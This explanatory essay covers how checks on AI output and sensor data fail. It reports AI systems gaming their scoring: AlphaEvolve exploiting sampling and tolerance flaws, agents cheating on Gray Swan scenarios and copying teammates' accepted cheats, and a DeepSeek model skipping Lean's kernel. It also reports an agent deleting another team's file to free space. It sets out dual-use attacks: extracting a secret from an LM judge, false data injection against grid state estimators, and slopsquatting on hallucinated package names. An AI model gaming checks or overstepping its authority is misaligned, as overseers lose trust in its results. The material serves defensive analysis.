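In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores what they produce, and the model writes variations on the highest-scoring programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying the system to 67 mathematical problems, where it improved on several known results. The paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

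Their first problem was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. A computer usually estimates an integral by sampling the function at a limited number of points. For example, if it samples every 0.1 between 0 and 1, a function that equals 1 very close to each sample point and 0 elsewhere appears to have an area of 1, though its true area is nearly zero. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score. The fabrication was easy to spot because earlier work had proved an upper limit of 0.411, but few open problems have a limit that tight. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, a setup that worked well on related problems.

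A search can also exploit a verifier's numerical tolerance. Terence Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) describes a search for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the distances were so small that the verifier counted them as equal. The tolerance might have been harmless if the points had been chosen without regard to the check.

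Gaps in what the scoring tested had a milder effect. In one puzzle, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one cell uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked for a program that works for every grid size but scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. The search found programs that were optimal for those sizes but unreliable for others.

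A learned component inside the check is a further weakness. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that knew it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but some wordings led it to do so, and the best programs got faster at extracting the answer this way. The team then stopped the leak by limiting the model to yes-or-no answers, although many of its answers were wrong. A system that retries until a language-model judge approves is exposed to the same kind of search for wordings that exploit the model.

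### How often do current models cheat?

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. NIST explains that developers have to design the training tasks carefully, or the model may settle on unintended solutions that score well. This is usually called *reward hacking*.

The habit can carry over to new tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that researchers trained on examples of such exploits and then tested on 13 types they had not seen. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, one still exploited flaws in about a quarter of cases and the other in fewer than 5%, so models that are about equally able to find flaws can differ in how often they use them.

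The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

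| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

These rates are not values of *f*. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, but also if it reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose or oversteps its authority. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which no test of free space would have caught.

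The rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents long tasks with tempting shortcuts, found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 earlier models. Even when the rate per run is low, the chance that an agent cheats at least once grows with the number of runs. At a rate of 0.8%, it reaches 55% over 100 independent runs.

Agents that share their work are not independent. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. On a new problem, with no record of anyone else's work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A verifier that rejects a bad output but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore make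 their next proposals worse.

### Can better tests keep up?

Hiding some of the tests helps, because a program that merely repeats the expected answers to the visible tests will usually fail on inputs it has never encountered. Hidden tests still miss errors on inputs they don't cover. Every verdict also reveals something about them, and a detailed score reveals more than a yes or no, so a long search can adapt to tests it never sees directly.

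In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as a judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little to it. A failed test alone can't distinguish a cheat from an honest mistake, but hidden tests may still be useful for finding wrong programs.

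Drawing new random tests after each program is fixed, as in Freivalds' test, prevents a search from adapting to particular inputs. But a wrong program may fail on only one input in a billion, and in ordinary testing no theorem like Freivalds' guarantees that random tests will catch the error.

Exact arithmetic removes the flaws that come from rounding. Tao recommends it, along with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. Neither would make up for a missing requirement. If the rules for the polygon don't require the corners to be different points, corners in the same place still have exactly equal distances.

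A tolerance can even be safe if a theorem justifies it. AlphaEvolve looked for ways to arrange spheres in 11 dimensions so that as many as possible touch a central one without overlapping. Rounding often keeps the computed overlap from reaching zero, but when it was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. This gave them an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

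The same team used deliberately pessimistic scoring for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments could miss it passing through a wall in between, so the researchers counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84. Even the lower figure is larger than the estimated volumes of the two earlier designs, about 1.74 and 1.77.

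Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, use AI agents to find scoring flaws that need repairing. Their program audits benchmarks for eight recurring kinds of flaw before anyone relies on them. Such an audit can reveal flaws in a scoring program, but finding none doesn't prove that the program is sound.

A developer can also keep the final check out of training. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This protection lasts only while nobody uses the results to decide what to do next. Suppose a final check passes 5% of faulty models. A developer who tests one faulty model has a 5% chance of releasing it. If the developer instead retrains and tests again after each failure, for up to 20 tests in all, and the retraining never fixes the fault, the chance of releasing a faulty model rises to 64%.

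Withholding feedback also has a drawback, since AlphaEvolve could not improve anything without scores. An alternative is to let a rough score guide the search but accept only results that pass a sound verifier. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a problem about finding small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a promising construction in three dimensions by scoring it on many examples. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a general proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could test. Flaws in AlphaEvolve's scoring could have wasted the team's time but could not have made Lean accept a false theorem. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof to translate, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

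## Can an attacker make false data consistent?

A search that exploits a flawed check doesn't change the data the check uses, but an outside attacker may be able to. Most verifiers compare an output with data such as sensor readings or a public list, and anyone who controls enough of that data can make a false output pass. Engineers have worked out exactly how much control an attacker needs for electricity grids, where the check is a short piece of algebra.

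### Forged readings in a power grid

A grid's control centre can't observe the whole grid directly. Meters at substations and on power lines send in readings, and a program uses them to estimate the grid's *state*, usually the voltage angle at each junction. Operators rely on that estimate when they decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more power. In a common simplified model, the readings depend on the state through a linear equation:

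*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of *n* unknown state values, *z* is the list of *m* readings, and *e* is noise. The matrix *H* is known and depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The program calculates *x̂*, an estimate of *x*, by least squares, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then calculates the size of the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ so that ordinary noise rarely triggers the alarm.

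Engineers long assumed that this test would also catch tampering. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that it doesn't. In their attack, called *false data injection*, the attacker picks any list of errors *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The proof takes three steps:

1. Weighted least squares multiplies the readings by a fixed matrix, so *x̂* = *Kz*, where *K* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W* and *W* contains the weights.
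2. Multiplying *K* by *H* gives the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The forged readings therefore give the estimate *K*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*.
3. The new residual is *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*, the same as before.

If the true readings passed, the forged ones pass too, however low the threshold and however large *c* is. The forged readings are exactly what the meters would have reported, noise included, if the state had been *x* + *c*. A better formula for the residual can't help, but knowledge from outside the readings, such as which states are plausible at that time of day, might.

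### An example with three meters

Suppose the state has two unknown values, *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 3. Three meters measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, so without noise they read (5, 3, 2). An attacker wants the control centre to believe that *x*₁ is 6. Choosing *c* = (1, 0) gives *a* = (1, 0, 1), so she adds 1 to the first and third readings.

| Readings | Least squares estimate | Size of each meter's residual | Result |
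|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2), true | (5, 3) | 0 | passes |
| (6, 3, 3), two readings forged | (6, 3) | 0 | passes |
| (6, 3, 2), one reading forged | (5.67, 3.33) | 0.33 | alarm |

In the last row, the alarm shows that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. The residuals of all three meters are the same size, and changing any one reading would restore agreement. The true readings could be (5, 3, 2), (6, 4, 2) or (6, 3, 3), so the operators can't recover the state even though they know they have been deceived.

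An attacker who controls any two of these three meters can avoid detection. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove in a longer version of their article that an attacker with access to more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an undetected attack. In practice, far fewer are usually enough, because each meter responds to only a few of the unknowns. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to insert a chosen error into one state value needed only 10 meters in most cases. An attacker who would accept any error needed no more than four, and an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second.

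The attacker also needs to know *H*, which changes whenever engineers take equipment out of service, and has to reach meters that often stand behind locked fences. Experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is only an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that attacks based on it may have limited impact on large grids.

Outside simulations, attackers have used the cruder method of replaying old data. Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010 and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them to the monitoring system while it interfered with the machines. The replayed readings were consistent with one another because they had been accurate when they were recorded.

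### Securing some of the meters

If the attacker can't alter the first two meters, the attack on the three-meter grid is impossible. The first entry of *Hc* is *c*₁ and the second is *c*₂, so leaving both readings unchanged forces both errors to be zero. The third entry, *c*₁ − *c*₂, is then also zero. The attacker can still alter the third reading, but this triggers the alarm, and the operators know which meter is wrong.

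If only the first meter is secured, the attacker can still change the other two readings to give (5, 4, 1), which passes because 5 − 4 = 1. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set has as many measurements as there are unknowns and determines the state by itself.

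A large grid has many unknowns, so complete protection is expensive. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) therefore proposes fast methods for choosing which meters to protect first and where to install additional secure ones. Protecting a meter by encrypting and signing its messages can stop an attacker from altering them on the way to the control centre, but a signature doesn't help if someone has tampered with the meter itself, which will then sign false readings.

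### Detecting corrupted sensors and correcting for them

Engineers may not know which sensors are safe but may be willing to assume that an attacker controls at most *q* of them. Two different states, *x* and *x*′, can be confused only if the attacker can make up the difference between the readings they produce. This gives one condition for detecting an attack and a stricter one for recovering the true state:

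- Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove that a system can detect any attack on up to *q* sensors that makes one state look like another exactly when every change of state alters more than *q* readings.
- Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove that a system can recover the true state despite *q* corrupted sensors exactly when every change of state alters more than 2*q* readings.

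Correction needs twice the redundancy that detection does because the attacker only has to change half of the readings that distinguish the true state from a false one. If two states differ in only 2*q* readings, she can change *q* of them to match the false state and leave the other *q* alone. The result is equally close to both states, so no program can tell which *q* readings are false.

In the three-meter grid, raising *x*₁ and *x*₂ by the same amount changes only two readings, so the system can detect one corrupted meter but can't correct its reading. Adding a fourth meter helps only if it measures the right quantity.

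| Meters | Fewest readings that a change of state can alter | Corrupted meters it can detect | Corrupted meters it can correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The same three and a second meter for *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The same three and a meter for *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With the sum as the fourth measurement, the true readings are (5, 3, 2, 8). If the attacker raises the first reading to 6, the state (5, 3) still fits the other three meters, and no other state fits more than two meters. The program can discard the false reading and continue.

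A system can't get the full benefit of both columns at once. Suppose the attacker changes two readings to give (6, 3, 3, 8). The state (6, 3) fits the first three meters, while the true state fits only the second and fourth. A program that assumes at most one meter is corrupt will change the fourth reading to match the others and return the false state. A program that abstains whenever the readings disagree will avoid this error, but it will also abstain when a single meter fails.

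Readings taken over time can add redundancy. Ten sensors that observe five unknowns at one moment can correct for at most two corrupted sensors, the same limit that counting gives for maximum consensus. If the unknowns change according to known rules, each sensor's readings gradually reveal more about them. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all such systems can then correct for corruption in fewer than half of their sensors, or up to four out of ten. Waiting longer does not raise this limit. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout but can make them report anything.

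Because the checks must tolerate noise, an attacker can hide small errors within the tolerance, and Liu and colleagues show how to add these to a false data injection attack. But if the attacker controls few enough sensors and all the residuals are small enough to pass, Lee and colleagues' bound limits the estimate's distance from the true state to a fixed multiple of the maximum noise. For the three-meter grid with noise of up to 0.1 and one corrupted meter, their formula gives a maximum distance of about 0.63.

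### Software packages that models invent

The records that a verifier consults can also be open to attackers, as they are in software. Programmers usually install *packages* of ready-made code from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model asked for code will often name packages to install, and some of them don't exist.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 19.7% were missing from the registries. The missing share averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In all, the models invented 205,474 different names.

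An attacker can make a package name that a model invented pass a registry lookup by registering it. The lookup is a fast hard check that rejects every unregistered name, but anyone can register an unused name on either registry. Once the attacker has uploaded malicious code under the invented name, the lookup succeeds and the programmer installs that code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. Spracklen and colleagues point out that comparing names with a list of known packages can't detect it.

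The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, and they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the recurring names by asking the model ordinary programming questions.

Newer models invent package names less often than the open models of 2024, but about as often as that year's commercial models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same kinds of prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov estimates that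 collecting names on this scale costs about $1,160.

A package that is in the registry today may not have been there when the model named it, so Churilov's study compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. Simple lookups can also reject good code. An earlier version of the study counted 26 correct import statements as inventions because the name used inside a program can differ from the name of the package that provides it.

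### Have attackers registered invented names?

The clearest documented case involved no attacker. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen, a security researcher, found instructions to run a package called react-codeshift, which had never existed. The name appears to combine two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It came from a batch of AI-written instruction files for coding agents, published in October 2025, and people had copied it into 237 code repositories. In January 2026, Eriksen registered the name with a harmless placeholder. Automatic scanners download every new package on its first day, but after that the placeholder still got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts alone can't show who downloaded it.

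Later reports describe working attacks. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers used names that popular AI assistants invent to run their own code on a user's machine. In August 2026, criminals published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the packages installed a remote-control program and another that stole data, and links their plausible names to AI hallucinations. A plausible name is weaker evidence of that link than a record of a model suggesting the name, because criminals were imitating the names of real packages long before language models wrote code.

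Churilov's figures suggest that attackers have so far claimed few of the available names. About 1% of the invented names gained a package within six months, and that count includes harmless packages. Part of the list happened to be public during those six months, but its names were registered at the same rate as the unpublished ones. However, one invented name received malware after the models had produced it, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

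### Better checks on packages

When models invent fewer package names, attackers have fewer names to register. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that retrieval, which gives a model relevant information before it answers, cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the model while it writes and is meant to eliminate invented names altogether. But if either method takes its list of valid names from the public registry, an attacker's package becomes valid as soon as she uploads it. Churilov describes the same weakness in a training method that uses the registry to teach models which names are real.

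The lookup fails even without an attacker, because a package can exist without being the one the programmer needs. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of model inventions, and found a package for each on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The tabula on PyPI formats text tables and last changed in 2012, whereas the PDF tool is called tabula-py. A programmer who wants the PDF tool needs to know that the package does that job and comes from the expected publisher, and the lookup doesn't confirm either.

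A company can instead keep its own list of approved packages, which strangers can't edit, or check names against an old copy of the registry. A copy from last January would exclude any name that an attacker registered in February. Like securing a meter, both methods put some of the verifier's data out of the attacker's reach. But they also reject some good packages, such as those released after the copy was made, and neither helps if an attacker's package was already in the list or copy.

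### Images and visual localisation

Camera data can also be forged consistently. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) extends the theory to nonlinear systems, where an attack can still leave no residual if it adds exactly the difference between the readings for two possible states. For a camera, this means replacing the image with one it could have taken somewhere else.

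In the earlier example with two level cameras, an attacker who can edit the second photograph could double the shift of every point between the two pictures. Each point would stay on its epipolar line, so every match would still pass the check, but the scene would appear half as large and half as far away.

Most attackers can't edit a camera's images, but they can put things in front of it. Researchers have made mapping software accept false loop closures by fixing copies of the same richly textured printed pattern in different places. Matches between two copies agree geometrically because the copies have the same shape. Such an attack may not need a majority of the matches. In the earlier calculation, 22 agreeing matches out of 100 were enough only because false matches were assumed to land at random, and a poster can be used to produce 22 that agree. A test that requires matches that don't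 all lie on one plane would reject a single flat poster, but not copies of a three-dimensional object.

Other experiments have used printed patches, or changes to pixels too small for people to notice, to mislead networks that interpret camera images. If the result is only scattered false matches, RANSAC will usually discard them or return no model. Returning no model may still serve the attacker's purpose if the vehicle can't continue without a position. A network that outputs a pose directly doesn't have the protection of RANSAC. Many of these experiments took place in simulations or staged scenes, so they give little idea of how often an attack would succeed on a working vehicle.

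Satellite positioning could expose a forged view, as it exposed 3D models that merged the sides of a palace. But anyone can edit a photograph's geotag, and researchers have misled GPS receivers by broadcasting forged signals. An attacker who forges both the view and the position can make them agree.

### What the attacker cannot reach

An attacker who controls everything a verifier reads can supply exactly the data that a false state of the world would produce, and no rule can then expose her. Every defence therefore relies on some measurement or record that the attacker can't change, such as the two secured meters in the small grid or the approved list for packages. The bounds for *q* corrupted sensors require enough uncorrupted sensors, but nobody needs to know which ones they are.

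As with false measurements in maximum consensus, engineers can't confirm that assumption from the data. They have to choose *q* from what they know about locks, passwords, suppliers and staff, and the number of devices can mislead them. A system with ten sensors that fail independently may tolerate four faults, but if all ten share a password, an attacker who learns it controls them all.

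## What does a proof checker guarantee about AI-written mathematics?

Proof checking is the strongest hard check now in wide use around a learned component. A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, so a proof checker doesn't rely on sensors or public registries that an attacker could corrupt. The checker also needs no tolerances, because logic has no noise.

A *formal proof* sets out every step, down to the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic, in a language that a program can check. People used to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had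 generated 13 million lines in 11 days. If human reviewers missed an error in one line per million, about 13 errors would remain, and any of them could invalidate the proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

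In Lean, a statement is a *type*, and a proof is an object of that type, called a *proof term*. Take the statement "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair: a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. The proof term for the whole statement is a function that takes such a pair and returns its parts in the opposite order. The *kernel*, the part of Lean that checks proof terms, confirms it in three steps:

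1. The input has the type "P and Q", so its first part proves P and its second part proves Q.
2. The output puts the second part first, so it has the type "Q and P".
3. The function therefore turns any proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P", as the statement requires.

If the function returned the parts in their original order, its output would have the type "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it. Long proofs need many more steps, but the kernel checks each step by fixed rules like these.

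Mathematicians and language models usually write short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, which other parts of Lean expand into a proof term. A bug in those parts, or a bad guess by the model, can produce a wrong term, but a correct kernel will reject it. The term is therefore a witness, as in a certifying algorithm, and the network that found it is not part of the trusted base.

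Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. Authors can add others, and anyone who adds Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`. A user can detect both shortcuts by having Lean list everything a theorem assumes.

### The results of 2026

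In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Those withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean made a difference. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code and errors were equally common in both groups, three unrelated errors would all fall among the unchecked papers about 17% of the time. If the three papers shared one mistake, the evidence would be even weaker. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel would reject a formal proof that depended on a wrong sign.

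Other major results have formal proofs. In September, OpenAI published Lean code with its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Naru News' *What is a formal proof?* reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, passed Lean's checks in November.

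### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number in Lean, so its designers chose to return 0 instead of −1. Lean will therefore accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero. The proof is correct for Lean's subtraction, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will take the theorem to mean something false.

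Some mistakes in a statement are easy to catch because they make it unprovable. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical, but a sound kernel will reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement true but too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a correct proof of it will pass.

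An author can also change what the symbols mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, "proved" that 1 + 0 = 0 with two lines of code. The first line redefines the plus sign as multiplication, and the second is true because 1 × 0 = 0. The standard tools of the time did not flag the problem, and Lean still displayed the statement as 1 + 0 = 0. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built three similar tricks that passed every kernel check, including one by a separately written kernel. The only way to catch them was to read the statements and definitions.

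Reading a statement can take a lot of work. Axiom's version of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the 26 exceptions that fit no general family. Buzzard considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, but a proof rules out some mistakes better than others. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no valid proof, but if it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would claim less than it should and still be provable.

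The post sets out four questions to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Even compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave Buzzard access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

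For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions. Buzzard expected no failures, but he found that the Lean code for around 38 of 290 theorems didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

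Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using the same questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. The kernels' agreement could not have revealed those overstatements, because kernels check only the Lean files, not the website's text.

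To guard against altered definitions, Rute proposed that a trusted person write the statement separately and that a program then test whether the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Lean's official tool for this is *comparator*. Lean's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, a category that includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs, regardless of the AI's intentions. As an example of reward hacking, Rute describes a model trained by reinforcement learning at the Chinese company DeepSeek that used only everyday commands and came upon a fault in Lean that let a theorem skip the kernel. Comparator still needs someone to write the trusted statement correctly.

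Language models haven't proved reliable enough to take over that job. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses a project in which Meta used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta counted 45,000 verified declarations and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that they matched the books. Lean users disputed the result. One examined a book for which Meta had claimed that 56% of the target statements were done, and found none without a fatal error. Another reported that the completed parts of the algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments come from an online discussion of individual books, not an audit of the project, and Hales lists the same project as a milestone. But they show that code can pass the kernel and a review by other models without matching what the textbook states.

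### Does the checked proof support the written one?

If the formal statement is right and Lean has accepted its proof, the theorem is established, but the paper written for human readers may contain a different argument that is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it instead returned a correct proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

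In their view, the usual procedure encourages this. An AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the statement, but the kernel doesn't check whether the code follows the paper. If the paper's argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one. The accepted proof still establishes the theorem, but each revision can take the code further from the paper.

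Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One concerns a lemma, an intermediate result, that bounds the derivatives of one function in terms of the derivatives of another. The paper's lemma bounds derivatives up to order *m* using derivatives of the second function up to order *m* + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs them up to order *m* + 5, so it is weaker.

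The paper's lemma may still be correct, even though Lean checked a weaker version. Both proofs break the function into waves and add up their contributions. For waves of frequency *k*, the contributions shrink like 1/*k*³ in the paper's proof and like 1/*k*⁴ in Lean's, which uses the extra derivative. In two dimensions, the sum is finite for any power above 2, so both sums are finite. But Lean's acceptance is no evidence for the stronger lemma, so anyone who wanted to use that lemma elsewhere would have to check the written argument.

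In a second example, the paper and the Lean code use different methods to reach different bounds on the effect of pressure, and neither bound can simply replace the other. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, so the dispute is only about the text.

The written paper still matters after a proof checker has verified the theorem, because mathematicians read proofs for ideas they can use on other problems. Few will look for those ideas in millions of lines of code. An incorrect paper about a true theorem could mislead both mathematicians and future AI models trained on it.

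#### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their example is a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, then no such *n* exists and *r* is undefined.

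The equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0, for example, always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0. Lean still accepts a translation of the passage. Its function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the identity becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. As with 2 − 3 = 0, Lean has substituted a default value for something that doesn't exist.

Their theorem is that no program can decide in every case whether *n* exists for equations with nine or more unknowns. This holds even if the program can use a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop. The proof builds an equation from a program so that *n* exists exactly when the program fails to stop on some input. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, and there is no limit to how hard it can get.

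The theorem rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, but not one that sometimes abstains. A cautious translator could require a proof that *n* exists before translating the passage, and return no translation if it can't find one. Such a translator would be sound but not complete, in the terms used for verifiers. Most mathematical papers also don't define numbers whose existence is this hard to settle, so the theorem is weak evidence of how often AI translators will fail in practice. The examples from OpenAI's code are better evidence, though two mismatches aren't enough to estimate a failure rate.

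Translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing it with the paper doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone must then check the second translation. A paper's author can do this better than most, because they know what each lemma is supposed to say and can look for it in the code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify its author's own research papers.

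### Can the kernel itself be wrong?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any starting number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, with no missing steps, and so did a version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

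de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs were responsible. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of certain complicated data types. Nanoda did inspect that part, but it omitted a different check. The proof put an expression that only the faulty nanoda would accept in exactly the place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect. With such a bug, someone can prove any statement at all, including a plain contradiction.

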